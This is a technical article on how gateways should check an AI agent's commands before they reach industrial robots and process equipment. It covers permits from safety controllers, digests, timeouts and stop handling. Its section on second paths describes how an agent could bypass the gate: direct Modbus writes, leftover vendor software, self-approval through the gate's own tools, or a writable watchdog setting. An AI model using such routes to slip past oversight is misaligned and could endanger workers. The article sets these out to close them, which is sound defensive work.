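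For the third condition, ISO 10218 limits the arm to 250 mm/s in the usual manual mode. An arm that takes 0.2 s to stop would travel at most 50 mm in that time, compared with 400 mm at a working speed of 2 m/s. The technician loses the protection of the fence but gains several others, whereas an override alone removes the curtain without adding any other protection.

Similar exchanges are possible during production. Muting is one, but it does not suit the robot cell's hand-loaded opening. The builder could instead use a certified function, available on many robots, that monitors the robot's position and speed. While the curtain is interrupted, the safety controller could confine the arm to the rear half of the cell, far enough from the opening that the arm would stop before a person could reach it. The robot would continue to sort parts there while the worker sets down the tray.

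The agent can use this well without having any authority over it. If it knows that the next tray is due in a minute, it can save the sorting at the rear for that minute, so production hardly pauses. It may also request the restricted mode in advance. The safety controller determines whether the conditions for the mode hold, monitors the limits and stops the arm when the arm exceeds them. If the agent makes the request at the wrong moment, at worst the robot slows down or stops.

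All this takes more engineering than an override input. Someone has to specify the mode, calculate its failure rate and distances, test it, and repeat some of this work after changes. A company that adds such a mode to a machine already in use should also check whether it is making a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates or increases a risk, and that calls, for example, for new protective devices that alter the safety control system. Whoever makes such a change takes on the duties of a manufacturer. Connecting an agent should not normally count if the agent only requests moves that the existing guards cover.

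### What credit a gateway check can claim

Risk credit is the amount by which a protective measure lets the designer relax the others. If a gateway check had full credit, the robot cell could use a weaker stop at the loading opening. For machinery, the check gets no credit, because the reliability of the ordinary control system does not count toward the rating of the safety function. TR 5469 allows AI at level C if it clearly provides "additional risk reduction" and its failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. A plant can test for this by removing the gateway from its risk assessment and checking whether the remaining risk is still acceptable. If it isn't, the plant has been relying on the gateway as an uncertified safety function.

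The process industry's standard, IEC 61511, is somewhat more permissive and allows an ordinary control system to count as a layer of protection that reduces a risk by a factor of up to 10.

Suppose that a wrong command would overfill a tank once a year, and that the company accepts one overflow in 10,000 years. If the company takes no credit for other checks, the shutdown system must fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, which requires SIL 3. If it takes credit for an ordinary check that stops nine out of ten wrong commands, the shutdown system may fail on one demand in 1,000, which is within SIL 2. The credit lowers the required level by one, so companies have a strong incentive to claim it.

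An agent gateway will often have trouble qualifying for even this much credit. The check must be independent of whatever caused the wrong command, which rules out a gateway that runs on the agent's server or consults the agent's language model. The company also needs evidence that the check catches nine wrong commands in ten and will still do so after the agent's next update. A fixed rule, such as "never open the inlet valve when the tank is more than 90% full", is much more likely to qualify if it has its own level sensor and small computer.

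Kindermann reports that some specialists want only light regulation for risk reduction below SIL 1, where a gateway check would fall. He is wary of developers who feed data into a system and are satisfied when it behaves well. Even at this level, he would ask for managed requirements, controlled versions and solid proof that the concept works. These demands are sensible for any gateway check in a risk assessment, and a team that cannot meet them should claim no risk reduction from the check.

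## How agent gateways of 2026 wait for a hardware permit

A gateway check decides which of an agent's commands reach the machine controller, even when a safety assessment gives the check no credit for reducing risk. Such checks matter more now that agents have a common way to operate equipment nobody set up specially for them. Several developers have responded by designing gates to go in front of that equipment. None of the designs fully describes how the gate should get approval from a certified safety controller, so a plant that wants a safety permit has to build part of the exchange itself.

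### How agents gained access to equipment

Laboratory and factory devices tend to have their own programming interfaces, and specialists can take weeks or months to connect them. Anthropic developed the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), at first with the HHMI Janelia Research Campus, to reduce this to hours or minutes. The user describes the device in plain-language tags inside the driver, or answers an agent's questions about it. From these tags, the driver produces a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. With this file, an agent can operate a device it has never encountered.

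The research preview is open to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers, and Anthropic intends to make the standard open source later. Universal Robots had early access and plans to support the standard, so one of its arms may soon receive both an agent's commands through MHS and stop commands from a safety PLC through PROFIsafe.

A limit in the reference file is a declared bound, such as "no faster than 1 m/s". Unlike a permit, it stays the same whatever is happening in the robot cell. An MHS driver could hold the arm to 1 m/s without any information about the worker at the loading opening. The limit also depends on an accurate description of the equipment. If someone forgets to mention a heavy gripper, the speed limit may be one that suits a light gripper. Anthropic's announcement mentions neither interlocks nor emergency stops, although the company is building safety evaluations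 with its partners and has promised guidance on safe deployment.

Anthropic acknowledges that its model Claude has limited spatial and physical reasoning. Researchers at Genentech had to explain to Claude that foam in the samples, not a software bug, was causing errors. An agent could similarly mistake a robot's light-curtain stop for a software bug and try to debug it, unless the gate reports why the robot stopped.

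### Four designs for the gate

**SINT Protocol** sends every request through a single function, the Policy Gateway. An adapter described in PkgStats' *@pshkv/sint-pdp-interceptor* turns an agent's tool call into a request with an agent identity, a resource, an action and parameters. It works with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to call tools. The gateway then performs ten steps, listed in Glama's *SINT Protocol*. It verifies a signed token that states what the agent may do and within what speed, force and area, checks for forbidden sequences of actions, and assigns the request to one of four tiers. Reading a sensor is in the lowest tier, T0, and goes through automatically. Moving a robot is in T2 and needs review, and irreversible actions are in T3 and need a person's approval.

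If a sensor detects a person in the workspace, the tier should rise by one, but the published formula takes the maximum of the base tier and the adjustments. Read literally, the formula would keep a robot move at its base tier of 2 even with a worker present, because the adjustment is only 1. The formula matches the description only if each adjustment is the raised tier rather than the increase. Anyone adopting SINT should test which one the code uses.

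The README also lists a "hardware safety controller roadmap" and a "hardware safety handshake fixture" (a file of test data). These file names show that the developers have considered an exchange with a safety controller, but the README gives no fields or states for either file, and none of the ten steps queries such a controller.

Ecosyste.ms' *SINT Protocol* dates SINT's code repository to March 2026 and shows one star and three forks as of mid-April. The project's preprint, *SINT Protocol* (2026), reports no validation on a real robot. It also warns that frequent approval requests could overburden operators, which is a serious concern for a line that makes 5,000 moves a day. SINT Labs does not present the system as a replacement for emergency-stop controllers or the safety standards.

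**The Governed Action Protocol (GAP)** and **OT Actuation Finality** are Internet-Drafts, and neither is an IETF standard. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. A draft expires after six months at most, and the IETF allows people to cite it only as "work in progress". Each of these two drafts has one author. Their heading, "Network Working Group", is a conventional label and does not mean that a working group has adopted them.

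*Governed Action Protocol (GAP)* (Shovan, 2026) divides every action into four phases. A device declares what it can do and marks any capability that could cause physical harm. An operator grants an agent the use of a capability within limits. The agent invokes the capability. The gateway then issues a receipt for its decision, whether or not it allowed the action. Shovan works for SynOI and has dedicated the specification to the public domain. The draft expires on 1 January 2027.

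A grant can carry preconditions. A safety permit would fit the type in which the gateway sends the action's arguments to an outside service, which returns "allowed" or "not allowed". But the gateway may cache the answer and reuse it for the same capability and arguments. A pick-and-place robot repeats the same move all day, so the gateway could allow the next move using an answer it cached before a worker reached into the robot's workspace. For a safety permit, the engineer should set the caching time to zero.

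For capabilities that could cause physical harm, Shovan also requires the gateway to reject negative numbers in any argument the grant limits, because a negative value usually indicates manipulation. This rule suits valves better than robots. A robot arm's coordinates are often negative simply because the part lies on the other side of the origin. To limit positions this way, an engineer would first have to move the origin to a corner of the cell.

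The second draft covers operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment. Das (2026) observes in *A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation* that a correctly signed and formatted command can still be the wrong one. The draft ties each approval to one exact command and has the last software before the device check that they match. Das, an independent inventor in India, published the draft in August and notes a related patent application. The draft expires on 28 February 2027.

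**RCAN** is a protocol specification for robots with a reference implementation called OpenCastor. Under its rule that "local safety always wins", neither a remote operator nor a language model may override a protective stop on the robot. RCAN's *SIL / PLe Safety Integrity Declarations* classifies this rule as relevant to safety, along with stopping when the network fails and blocking risky actions until a person confirms them. Access control and logging do not count as safety functions because their failure does not directly cause a hazardous movement. A robot that needs PL d or PL e must also have a hardware safety system. RCAN states that conformance with the protocol is not a safety rating and that nobody has independently certified OpenCastor.

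OpenCastor evaluates its safety rules before it calls the language model. This keeps the model from interfering with the check, but the result can be out of date by the time the model answers. If the model takes three seconds, a worker could reach in during that time. The robot therefore needs another check after the model answers, as close as possible to when the command is sent.

### One move through the gate

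The sequence below combines Das's rules for tying an approval to a command with the kinds of checks that SINT performs, and adds a permit query to suit the robot cell. Suppose the agent wants the arm to take a part from slot 7 of the tray and place it in the fixture at 1.0 m/s.

1. **Request.** The gateway turns the agent's call into a structured record and holds it.
2. **Authority and limits.** The gateway verifies that this agent may move this arm, that 1.0 m/s is within its limit, and that the robot is in automatic mode and not locked out for maintenance. Most bad requests should end here.
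3. **Digest.** The gateway writes the device, the target points, the speed, the units and the mode in a fixed form and computes a digest. This is a short code, here called D1, that changes if any of these details changes.
4. **Permit query.** The gateway sends D1 and a new random number to a small program that reads the safety controller's status.
5. **Answer.** The program finds the light curtain clear, the door closed and no reset outstanding. It returns "conditions met" together with D1, the random number and the time.
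6. **Authority to send.** The gateway issues a one-time authority for D1. It names the one component that may use it and, as in Das's example, expires after five seconds.
7. **Recheck.** That component computes the digest again from the command it is about to send and compares it with D1. It also checks the robot's mode and reads the safety status once more.
8. **Single use.** The component marks the authority as used and sends the command in one indivisible operation.
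9. **Record.** The gateway logs the request, the permit, the decision and the result.

Das calls the component in steps 7 and 8 the actuation sink, "the last software component that can still refuse before I/O changes". In the robot cell, this is the program that sends commands to the robot controller. The program does not qualify as the sink if a command can reach the robot without passing through it.

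The exchange needs the random number as well as the digest. The robot may make the same move hundreds of times a day, and every request for it produces the same digest, D1. With the digest alone, a "conditions met" reply from this morning would match this afternoon's request.

When putting a command into the fixed form in step 3, the gateway also needs to convert units, because 1.0 m/s and 1,000 mm/s are the same speed but produce different digests. Das requires the digest to include the scale and units but lets each implementer choose how to arrange the data, so a gateway and a sink from different vendors might compute different digests for the same command. The sink would then refuse a valid command, which is safe, but an engineer might need some time to find the cause.

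The sink marks the authority as used before it sends the command. If it crashes between the two steps, the authority cannot be used again, and the arm may or may not have moved. The gateway should not resend the command on its own. The agent has to find out where the arm is and make a new request, which needs a new permit.

The record should also begin before the motion, so that a crash can't leave a movement unrecorded. In Das's design, the gateway stores its evidence before it issues the authority. Each SINT log entry includes a digest of the previous one, so a later deletion or change breaks the chain. GAP numbers its receipts consecutively for a similar purpose. Such records help investigators establish which permit the gateway relied on, but they can't show that the curtain's status was correct.

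### Swapped, replayed and queued commands

In each of the following cases the gateway has already approved the move at 1.0 m/s.

| What happens after approval | What the sink detects | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something changes the speed to 1.8 m/s | the new digest differs from D1 | refused |
| A network fault delivers the same command twice | the authority is already used | second copy refused |
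| The command goes to the neighbouring cell | the authority names a different sink | refused |
| The command waits eight seconds in a queue | the authority has expired | refused |
| A technician switches the robot to manual after two seconds | the mode has changed | refused |
| A worker reaches in after two seconds | depends on how the sink reads the safety status | see below |

The permit exists to handle the last case, but the draft treats that case inconsistently. Das requires the sink to recheck the mode and interlocks for a queued command, but the draft's sample code for the sink compares the mode and doesn't test the interlocks separately. Das defines the digest to include the interlock flags, so the sink would detect a change if it took the flags from a fresh reading. If it copied them from the queued command, the digest would match and the command would go out. A builder should follow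 the written requirement rather than the sample code and read the safety status again in step 7.

The gateway needs this check despite the five-second lifetime, because a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed ISO 13855 uses, covers 8 m in that time. Even when a status is only 50 ms old, a hand moving at 2 m/s can have travelled 100 mm. With the recheck, the gateway rarely sends a command into an occupied cell, and the safety controller has to handle the remaining cases.

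Approving one command at a time becomes awkward when an agent writes a script. While testing MHS, Anthropic observed Claude adjusting a laser, watching the beam through a camera and then writing a program that could align the laser without further reasoning. Such a program may send a long series of small corrections, each depending on the latest camera image, so nobody can compute their digests in advance. A digest of the script would show that the script had not changed, but not whether its next correction was acceptable.

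For such work, Das allows an envelope, which is a band of values that a full evaluation approves for certain devices, in one mode and through one sink, until a set time. Each command inside the band still needs its own digest and its own use of an authority, but the gateway can decide locally. A command for another device, a value outside the band, or a change of mode or policy sends the request back for full evaluation. A builder should add an opened interlock to this list, because otherwise the laser script could keep sending corrections after someone had opened the enclosure.

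Approval for a job does not cover every movement in it. Das separates a production system's command to start a job from the robot's command to execute a trajectory, and the start command must not authorize an arbitrary position of the arm. Similarly, a paper permit-to-work or a change ticket may be one input to the decision, but it cannot count as approval for a particular command.

### What "override_authorized" could override

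One line in Das's sample code deserves a close look. In simplified form it reads:

if interlock_open and not override_authorized: refuse

The gateway therefore refuses a command when an interlock is open, unless someone has authorized an override. Das does not define what "override_authorized" tests or which interlocks it covers. The draft also includes a true-or-false field for an override and a separate command type, INHIBIT_OVERRIDE. Approval to enable an output must not count as approval for INHIBIT_OVERRIDE. Override bits go through the full evaluation by default, and one of the failures the draft is meant to prevent is an interlock-ignore flag being set after approval.

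The effect of the branch depends on what the open interlock protects and on what the gateway can write to:

- **Ordinary interlock.** Suppose low coolant pressure blocks a grinding motor and an engineer needs to run it briefly for a test. The override lets the command through. If the machine controller does not check the pressure itself, the motor runs. This can be reasonable when the plant has marked the interlock as bypassable and a person has approved the test.
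- **Light curtain, with the gateway limited to motion commands.** The safety controller keeps the arm still, so the override produces only a pointless command and a misleading entry in the log.
- **Light curtain, with the gateway able to write to the safety program.** The command itself may now be "ignore curtain", which takes the safety controller out of the decision.

A builder can rule out the third case by giving the gateway no way to write to the safety program, and can avoid the second by moving the safety permit out of this branch:

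if not safety_permit_valid: refuse

if ordinary_interlock_open and not override_authorized: refuse

The first line has no exception, so approval from an agent or a manager cannot change its result. The second line leaves maintenance staff the flexibility they need for coolant and similar matters. A person should approve those cases. Das lets an agent propose a physical action but advises against making an agent the only checker, except for routine commands inside an approved envelope.

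Das keeps trip logic out of the gateway. In a process plant, that logic belongs to the safety instrumented system, which shuts the process down when a measurement passes a limit, even if the gateway approved the command that caused it. Commands that stay within the limits still need the gateway's approval, because in Das's view most harmful commands never reach a trip limit. The gateway is there to catch mistakes such as an agent setting a pressure to 18 bar instead of 8, which could ruin a batch in a vessel that trips at 20 bar. Moving the trip logic into the gateway would add nothing to this protection and would make the shutdown depend on a server.

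### Reading the safety controller without writing to it

The simplest connection from the safety controller to the gateway is a wire from an ordinary signalling output on the controller to an input module on the gateway's side. The controller keeps the output on while its conditions are met. The input can only sense a voltage, so even an attacker with full control of the gateway cannot send a command back along the wire.

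A wire carries no digest, however, so in the robot cell the small program from step 4 adds it. The program runs on an ordinary computer beside the safety controller. It receives the query, reads the wire, and attaches the digest and random number to its answer. A query tied to one exact action has to send data toward the safety controller, but the data stops at this program, so nothing reaches the controller and the one-way rule holds.

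The arrangement works because the light curtain's state doesn't depend on which part the robot is about to move. The program needs only a table of the conditions for each type of action. A move near the loading opening might require a clear curtain, whereas sorting at the rear might require only that the safety controller's restricted mode is active. The program is ordinary software, so a fault in it could still produce a false "conditions met". If the safety controller switched a second wire on and off several times a second, the program could detect that the controller had stopped working.

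Over a network, one-way access depends on settings. Beckhoff's lock inputs, for example, are readable but not writable over OPC UA. Engineers should test such a restriction by trying to write from the gateway's own account, because a software update or a shared password may have removed it. With OPC UA Safety, the gateway should have access only to the diagnostic interface. The OPC Foundation defines a separate interface through which engineers set identifiers and the watchdog time during commissioning. A gateway with access to this second interface could lengthen the watchdog time without changing the curtain's signal.

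MHS needs the same restriction. It works with any device that has a programmable interface, which could include a safety controller. A driver for a safety controller should offer the "read" command but not "write".

Developers can take some of the signals from an existing standard on automated machine tending. *Physical device control*, the entry for that standard from the Senegalese standards body ASN, covers a safety interface and a control interface. The standard describes each signal's function, shows the timing between signals in flow charts and gives examples of how safety functions depend on one another. An agent's gateway has to coordinate with the cell in much the same way as a robot has to coordinate with the machine tool it loads.

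Under RCAN, a software stop counts as a supplementary measure beside a hardware system only if the two share no software, power supply or input and output path. A gateway that relies on the safety controller's permit depends on the same controller and light curtain as the hardware stop. If the curtain fails to detect a hand, the controller grants the permit and does not trigger the stop, so the risk assessment cannot count the permit as independent protection against that failure.

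### Second paths to the same motor

SINT guarantees that no agent action bypasses its Policy Gateway. The guarantee rests on a state model in which a request can reach the "acting" state only after the gateway has evaluated it. The model does not cover commands sent straight to the robot controller, because they never become requests.

Das therefore treats the wiring and the network as part of the design. In one of the draft's examples, an agent receives approval through the gateway and then writes directly to the device over Modbus, an old and widely used industrial protocol. A Modbus write often contains just a register number and a value, with nothing a device could tie an approval to. If the direct connection can switch the same output, it is an open alternate path, and the plant must close it or put it on a list of known exceptions.

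A robot cell can have many such paths:

- **Other ways to use the same driver.** An agent can operate MHS devices through MCP, the command line or code files. A gate that inspects only MCP calls misses the other two.
- **The manufacturer's own software.** One microscopy rig at Janelia used seven vendor programs before researchers connected it through MHS. Any of these programs left on the computer could probably still command its instrument, and an agent that can operate the computer may find it.
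- **Operator panels and remote access.** People need the panel when the gateway is down. A stolen remote session can reach everything that its owner could.
- **The gate's own controls.** Glama lists 21 tools that SINT's server offers over MCP, including tools for approving a pending action, issuing a token and adding another server. An agent with access to the approval tool might approve its own request. SINT's production settings include operator keys for approvals, which should prevent this, but a plant should try it before relying on them. Shovan forbids whoever triggered an action from approving it.

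The most reliable remedy is to make the device reachable only through the sink. The robot controller can sit on its own network segment, with the sink as the only computer connected to both sides. The agent's computer should not hold the controller's passwords or the keys that sign approvals. An engineer can test this setup by trying to connect to the robot directly from the agent's computer. If the connection succeeds, an agent could do the same and operate the robot without a permit.

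If a command reaches the machine by a path that bypasses the gate, the light curtain still works and the safety controller still protects a worker who reaches in. But the plant loses the gate's other checks, which cover the speed limit, the empty fixture, the agent's authority and the record. The safety controller does not check whether a move was approved, so it would not stop an unapproved move from crushing a part.

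Closing every path at once would stop many plants. Das suggests first installing the sink at one interface that a new AI assistant uses to send commands, and leaving the hardwired operator panel as it is. Staff then count the refused commands that would otherwise have reached the machine, measure the added delay, and extend the gate zone by zone. During this period the panel stays on the list of exceptions, and nobody should describe the robot as fully gated.

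## What a missing answer means: advisory and mandatory permits

A lost message can keep a permit from reaching the gateway even when the loading opening is empty and the safety controller is working correctly. If the permit is mandatory, the gateway must not send the action without it, so a single lost message can hold up the robot. If the permit is advisory, the gateway still asks for it and records the result, but a missing answer does not by itself block the action. In both cases, the safety controller can cut power to the motors.

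### Three clocks

Three separate time limits apply, and the word "timeout" could describe any of them.

| Clock | Starts when | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Wait timeout | the gateway sends the permit query | the gateway stops waiting for an answer |
| Permit lifetime | the gateway sends the permit query | the gateway can no longer use the grant to send the action |
| Watchdog | a safety device receives a valid message | the safety device puts the machine into its safe state |

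The first two run in ordinary software and affect only whether a command goes out. Only the watchdog, which safety networks use to detect a broken link, can stop a moving arm. Setting a 300 ms wait timeout in the gateway therefore does not make the robot stop after 300 ms without an answer.

Starting the permit lifetime at the query is safer than starting it when the grant arrives, because the program beside the safety controller may have read the light curtain at any moment since the query. With a 300 ms wait and a 500 ms lifetime counted from arrival, the gateway could act on a reading that is 800 ms old, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.28 m in that time. Counting from the query limits the age to 500 ms and the distance to 0.8 m, and the gateway needs only its own clock.

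A gateway that relies on another computer's time stamp has to allow for the difference between the two clocks. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a declared maximum difference from the time limit. If the clocks may differ by up to 50 ms, a 500 ms limit becomes 450 ms. The gateway cannot confirm that the declared maximum is correct.

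The XAIR system rechecks commands from AI planners and other software just before release. It measures a command's age from the moment the planner made its decision. In the main example, a language-model planner takes about a second to decide to restart a conveyor, and during that second an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The decision would be out of date even with a fresh permit, so a gateway that serves slow agents should also limit the age of the request.

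### What the gateway does with each answer

| What happens | Mandatory permit | Advisory permit |
|---|---|---|
| A grant arrives in time | recheck, then send | record it, then send |
| A refusal arrives | hold the action and give the agent the reason | record it and ask a person before sending |
| The answer reports a fault or fails a check | hold the action and alert maintenance | record it, then proceed, slow down or ask a person |
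| No answer arrives before the wait timeout | close the request without sending | record the silence, then proceed, slow down or ask a person |
| The answer arrives late | discard it, apart from a log entry | log it; after a late refusal, request a halt |
| The grant expires before the command goes out | do not send; require a new request | query again, or treat it as silence |

The plant has to choose among the advisory options in advance for each type of action. Otherwise a programmer will make the choice by accident, through whatever the code does when a call returns nothing.

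Silence and refusal need separate entries because they mean different things. A refusal means that a condition is not met, perhaps because someone is at the opening. Under an advisory permit, the gateway could still send the command after a refusal, but the motors would probably have no power. Silence gives no information about the opening, so the agent should not conclude from it that a person is there.

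*AGM* (2026) describes a system that tracks a robot's progress through a task. If its checking service fails, the service returns a special marker instead of a verdict. The system then holds and tries again after a pause, and it never infers a verdict from a failed query.

After a mandatory permit times out, a retry needs a new request with a new random number. The gateway should also repeat its own checks, because the agent may have changed its plan or someone may have put the robot into manual mode.

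### What the published designs do about silence

GAP, the OT draft, RCAN and SINT all refuse to treat silence as approval, but they are not all waiting for the same answer.

Shovan's GAP draft also uses the word "advisory", but with a different meaning. An unsigned answer from an outside service is advisory, and a signed one is enforcing. The gateway may allow an action based on an enforcing answer alone, but must not do so based on an advisory answer alone. An unsigned "not allowed" can still block the action. An advisory answer in this sense can therefore serve as a mandatory permit if the gateway requires it alongside its other conditions. The draft labels this distinction "DESIGN", so a buyer should check whether a given gateway implements it. The parameters for the outside query do not include a wait timeout, so the builder has to add one.

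Shovan gives firmer rules for human approval. If an action is irreversible or could cause physical harm, the gateway must refuse to register any approval procedure in which a timeout leads to approval. A device that has lost contact with the gateway must refuse such actions once its list of withdrawn authorizations is out of date.

The one exception is a "break-glass" token, which authorizes named emergency actions in advance and has a recommended validity of four hours. It can replace the gateway's approval, but it contains no information about the light curtain.

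Das states the rule as "Timeout MUST NOT actuate." A command that differs from the approved one must be refused, not just logged. Under these rules, a permit inside the gate itself cannot be advisory.

Under RCAN, the gate waits for an answer from a person and does not query a safety controller. The action does not proceed if the operator does not confirm or cannot be reached, or if the system is uncertain. According to RCAN's *Safety Architecture*, the command has the status PENDING_AUTH until someone with sufficient rights sends a signed authorization, and the agent can't reissue the command in the meantime.

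According to Glama's copy of the README, SINT's gateway denies an action if one of its own policy checks, log entries, budget checks or rate limits cannot finish. A request also fails if a human approval times out. The same rule would cover a hardware permit if the builder installed the query as one of the policy checks. The rule is recent. In the April 2026 README, failures in the budget and rate-limit services did not block actions, so anyone running an older copy should test what it does.

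A person may take minutes to approve an action, far longer than a 500 ms permit lasts. Shovan requires approval stages for irreversible or critical actions to last at least 30 seconds. The gateway should therefore get the person's approval first and query the safety controller last. Otherwise, the permit would expire while the person was still reading the request.

### A permit with a 300 ms wait and a 500 ms lifetime

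Suppose the agent in the robot cell requests a move, and the gateway uses a mandatory permit with these two limits. The light curtain is 400 mm from the robot, and the arm takes 0.2 s to stop.

| Time | Event | Permit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The gateway sends the query. | requested |
| 120 ms | The grant arrives. | valid |
| 200 ms | A last reading shows a clear curtain, and the gateway sends the command. | used |
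| 210 ms | A worker's hand breaks the light curtain. | would still be valid if unused |
| by 410 ms | The safety controller has cut the power and the arm stands still. | would still be valid if unused |
| 500 ms | The lifetime ends. | expired |

At 2 m/s, the hand needs 200 ms to cover the 400 mm, so it could reach the robot at 410 ms. The gateway worked correctly, but its permit would have been valid for another 90 ms. Only the light curtain, the safety controller and the contactors protected the worker.

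A shorter lifetime would not have helped, because the command had left 10 ms before the hand arrived. Some delay remains between the gateway's last check and the movement, however late that check is.

D'Agati and colleagues measured this check-to-use delay. They had software request conveyor restarts, paused the line at chosen moments, and recorded which outdated commands still went out. The tests used emulated and physical cells, small computer boards and OpenPLC, a software PLC. When a pause came before release, checking only the command's age let every outdated restart through, while checks that also read the state of the line caught all of them.

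The later pauses were harder to catch. A check that used a copy of the line's state always left a gap, and it missed pauses that came anywhere from a few milliseconds to more than 100 ms after submission. The gap closed only when the controller that held the original state made the check itself, in the same program cycle that started the conveyor. Similarly, the robot controller in the robot cell could read the curtain's status as an ordinary input just before it starts a move. If the hand arrived first, the move might then never begin.

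Even an up-to-date reading can miss an interruption that has already ended. A worker might reach in, shift the tray and withdraw before the robot controller checks, so that the curtain is clear again but the part is no longer in slot 7. D'Agati and colleagues handle such cases with a version number that increases at every change. The command carries the number that the gateway last read, and the controller refuses the command if its own number has changed since then. If the robot cell's curtain restarts without a manual reset, the builder could add a counter of interruptions to serve as the version number.

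These are results from a prototype with software controllers, and the researchers do not present XAIR as a safety system.

### A late grant and a reused answer

Now suppose the grant arrives at 340 ms. The gateway stopped waiting at 300 ms, closed the request and reported to the agent that no answer had come. The gateway should discard the grant, even though 160 ms of the lifetime remain.

The agent may have reacted in those 40 ms, for example by requesting a different move or the same one again. If the gateway then acted on the first request, the robot could receive two commands when the agent wanted one. The gateway must not apply the late grant to the new request either, and it can use the grant's random number to tell which request the grant answers.

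With an advisory permit, the gateway may already have sent the move at 300 ms. A late grant then changes nothing, but after a late refusal the gateway should ask the robot controller to halt and should also tell an operator. The safety controller has probably stopped the arm by then if a person is in the opening.

Reusing an answer is worse than accepting a late one. If the gateway reused the grant from 120 ms for an identical move a minute later, a person could have walked 96 m in the meantime.

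Gateways also keep old results so that, if a reply gets lost and the agent repeats its request, they can return the earlier result instead of moving the robot twice. Shovan limits this storage to 60 seconds for actions that could cause physical harm. The gateway must mark the result as a replay and confirm that the arguments match and that the agent's authorization is still in force. These checks do not include the state of the machine, so an engineer should use the stored result only to determine whether an action has already happened, never as a permit for another move.

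### What blocking costs

If an agent makes 10,000 requests a day and 0.1% of them get no answer in time, the gateway holds

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 requests a day

The time lost depends mostly on what happens next. If the agent waits a second and makes a new request that succeeds, the ten delays add up to about 13 seconds a day. If a person has to walk over and clear each one, which takes two minutes, they add up to 20 minutes.

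If failures were independent, a request and its retry would both fail only about once in 100 days. But a network switch that takes five minutes to restart holds up about 35 requests at this rate, and retries during those minutes don't help. One such outage every three or four days gives the same average of ten missing answers a day. An engineer should therefore check whether missing answers come singly or in clusters before deciding how to handle them.

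Longer jobs are more likely to be interrupted. If a job needs 20 moves, each with its own permit, and each permit request has a 0.1% chance of going unanswered, the chance that at least one goes unanswered is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. A job that cannot tolerate an interruption halfway needs a safe place to pause, such as an empty fixture where the robot can put down its part.

The recheck can cost far more than silence if it compares too much. Suppose the gateway takes two readings 80 ms apart and refuses the command if anything in the cell's status record has changed. A temperature sensor that updates the record ten times a second will fall between the two readings in

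10 × 0.08 = 0.8

or 80% of cases. The gateway would then refuse 8,000 of the 10,000 requests because of a temperature that has nothing to do with the curtain. D'Agati and colleagues found that comparing a version number for the whole record could block every valid command. Comparing only the values that the action depended on avoided refusals caused by unrelated updates. For the robot cell, these would be the light curtain, the door, the reset and the mode.

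*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, uses a gate that rejects ordinary actions if the state is out of date or the checker fails. The tradeoff is that the robot can become unavailable when the gate, clock or network goes down. The design also requires that a crash of the gate not let the model's raw command through. Engineers should test this by switching the gate off while a request is waiting.

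### Choosing the wait timeout

To choose the timeout, an engineer can run the permit query for a week or two, including shift changes, backups and software updates, and record how long each answer takes. Suppose that, out of 10,000 queries a day, 2% of answers take longer than 100 ms, 0.1% longer than 300 ms, and 0.08% longer than a second. Raising the timeout from 100 to 300 ms reduces the held requests from 200 a day to 10. Raising it to a full second prevents only two more, because the other eight answers are lost.

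The gateway's own processing is usually a small part of the delay. SINT's preprint reports that its gateway adds 5.1 ms or less in 99% of cases on a laptop-class processor. Distance can add more delay than that. In D'Agati and colleagues' test setups, opening a connection typically took 6.6 ms over local Wi-Fi and 62 ms over a wide-area link. A permit query that opens several connections to a distant server could use up most of a 300 ms timeout even when nothing has gone wrong.

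If the wait timeout and the permit lifetime both start with the query, the timeout plus the time needed to recheck and send the command must be less than the lifetime. A 300 ms wait plus 80 ms to recheck and send takes 380 ms, which fits within a 500 ms lifetime. With a one-second wait, some grants would expire before they arrived. A new query is better than a very long wait because it also brings a newer reading.

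A longer watchdog time increases the safety distance, but a wait timeout that is 100 ms too long reduces production only slightly, because the robot has not yet received the command. Engineers can therefore allow extra time in the wait timeout while keeping the lifetime short.

If permit requests repeatedly go unanswered, the gateway should eventually alert a person. For example, after three unanswered requests in a row, it can stop accepting new ones for that robot and notify maintenance. Retrying is less dangerous here than it was on the Therac-25 because each attempt needs a fresh permit. But an agent that retries all night can keep the production count close to normal, so staff may not notice that the network is failing.

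### Stop commands must not wait

Blocking a command when its permit request goes unanswered makes sense only if the command starts or increases motion. For example, an agent may notice that the gripper has dropped a part and ask for a halt. If the halt needed a permit, a network fault would delay it by 300 ms and then block it. An arm moving at 1 m/s would travel 30 cm during the delay and then keep moving.

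XAIR therefore accepts any correctly formatted stop message, even if data is old, the database is unreachable or a condition has failed. The plant's operators define which types of action count as stops, so an agent cannot get a motion command through by calling it a stop. If the operators forget to classify a stop command, XAIR treats it like any other request and may block it, so a commissioning test should send every stop command with the permit service switched off.

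A stop also has to cancel earlier commands that are still pending. Otherwise a move that was waiting for its permit could go out after the stop and restart the arm. XAIR records the time of the stop and rejects every command for the same equipment that an agent decided on before then. A command that has already passed its last check can still go out, which is another reason emergency stops need their own circuit.

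Das forbids turning a missing approval into permission to "change a physical output". Read literally, this rule would also forbid switching a motor off without approval. The draft's list of command types has no separate entry for stops, so a builder should add one.

Under RCAN, safety messages go ahead of all queued commands. But an example configuration in its *Safety Architecture* sets a minimum confidence of 0.50 for emergency stops. RCAN rejects an action if the model's reported confidence is below the minimum, so with this setting a model with 40% confidence that there was an emergency could not stop the robot. A needless stop usually does little harm, so the threshold should be zero.

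*AuthGuard-R* approves a small set of emergency actions in advance, including stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. The design sets narrow conditions on these actions. Returning to a safe position involves movement, and a worker may be standing in the way. In the robot cell, the arm should therefore stop without a permit but get one before it retreats.

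For equipment whose safe state is running, such as the reactor's cooling pump, the exemption applies to "start" instead of "stop".

### When the conditions change during a move

If an arm had to stop when its permit expired, it could never finish a three-second move on a 500 ms permit. A permit's lifetime limits only when the gateway may send a command. Once the command is sent, the safety controller monitors the conditions that protect people, and the machine controller monitors the rest.

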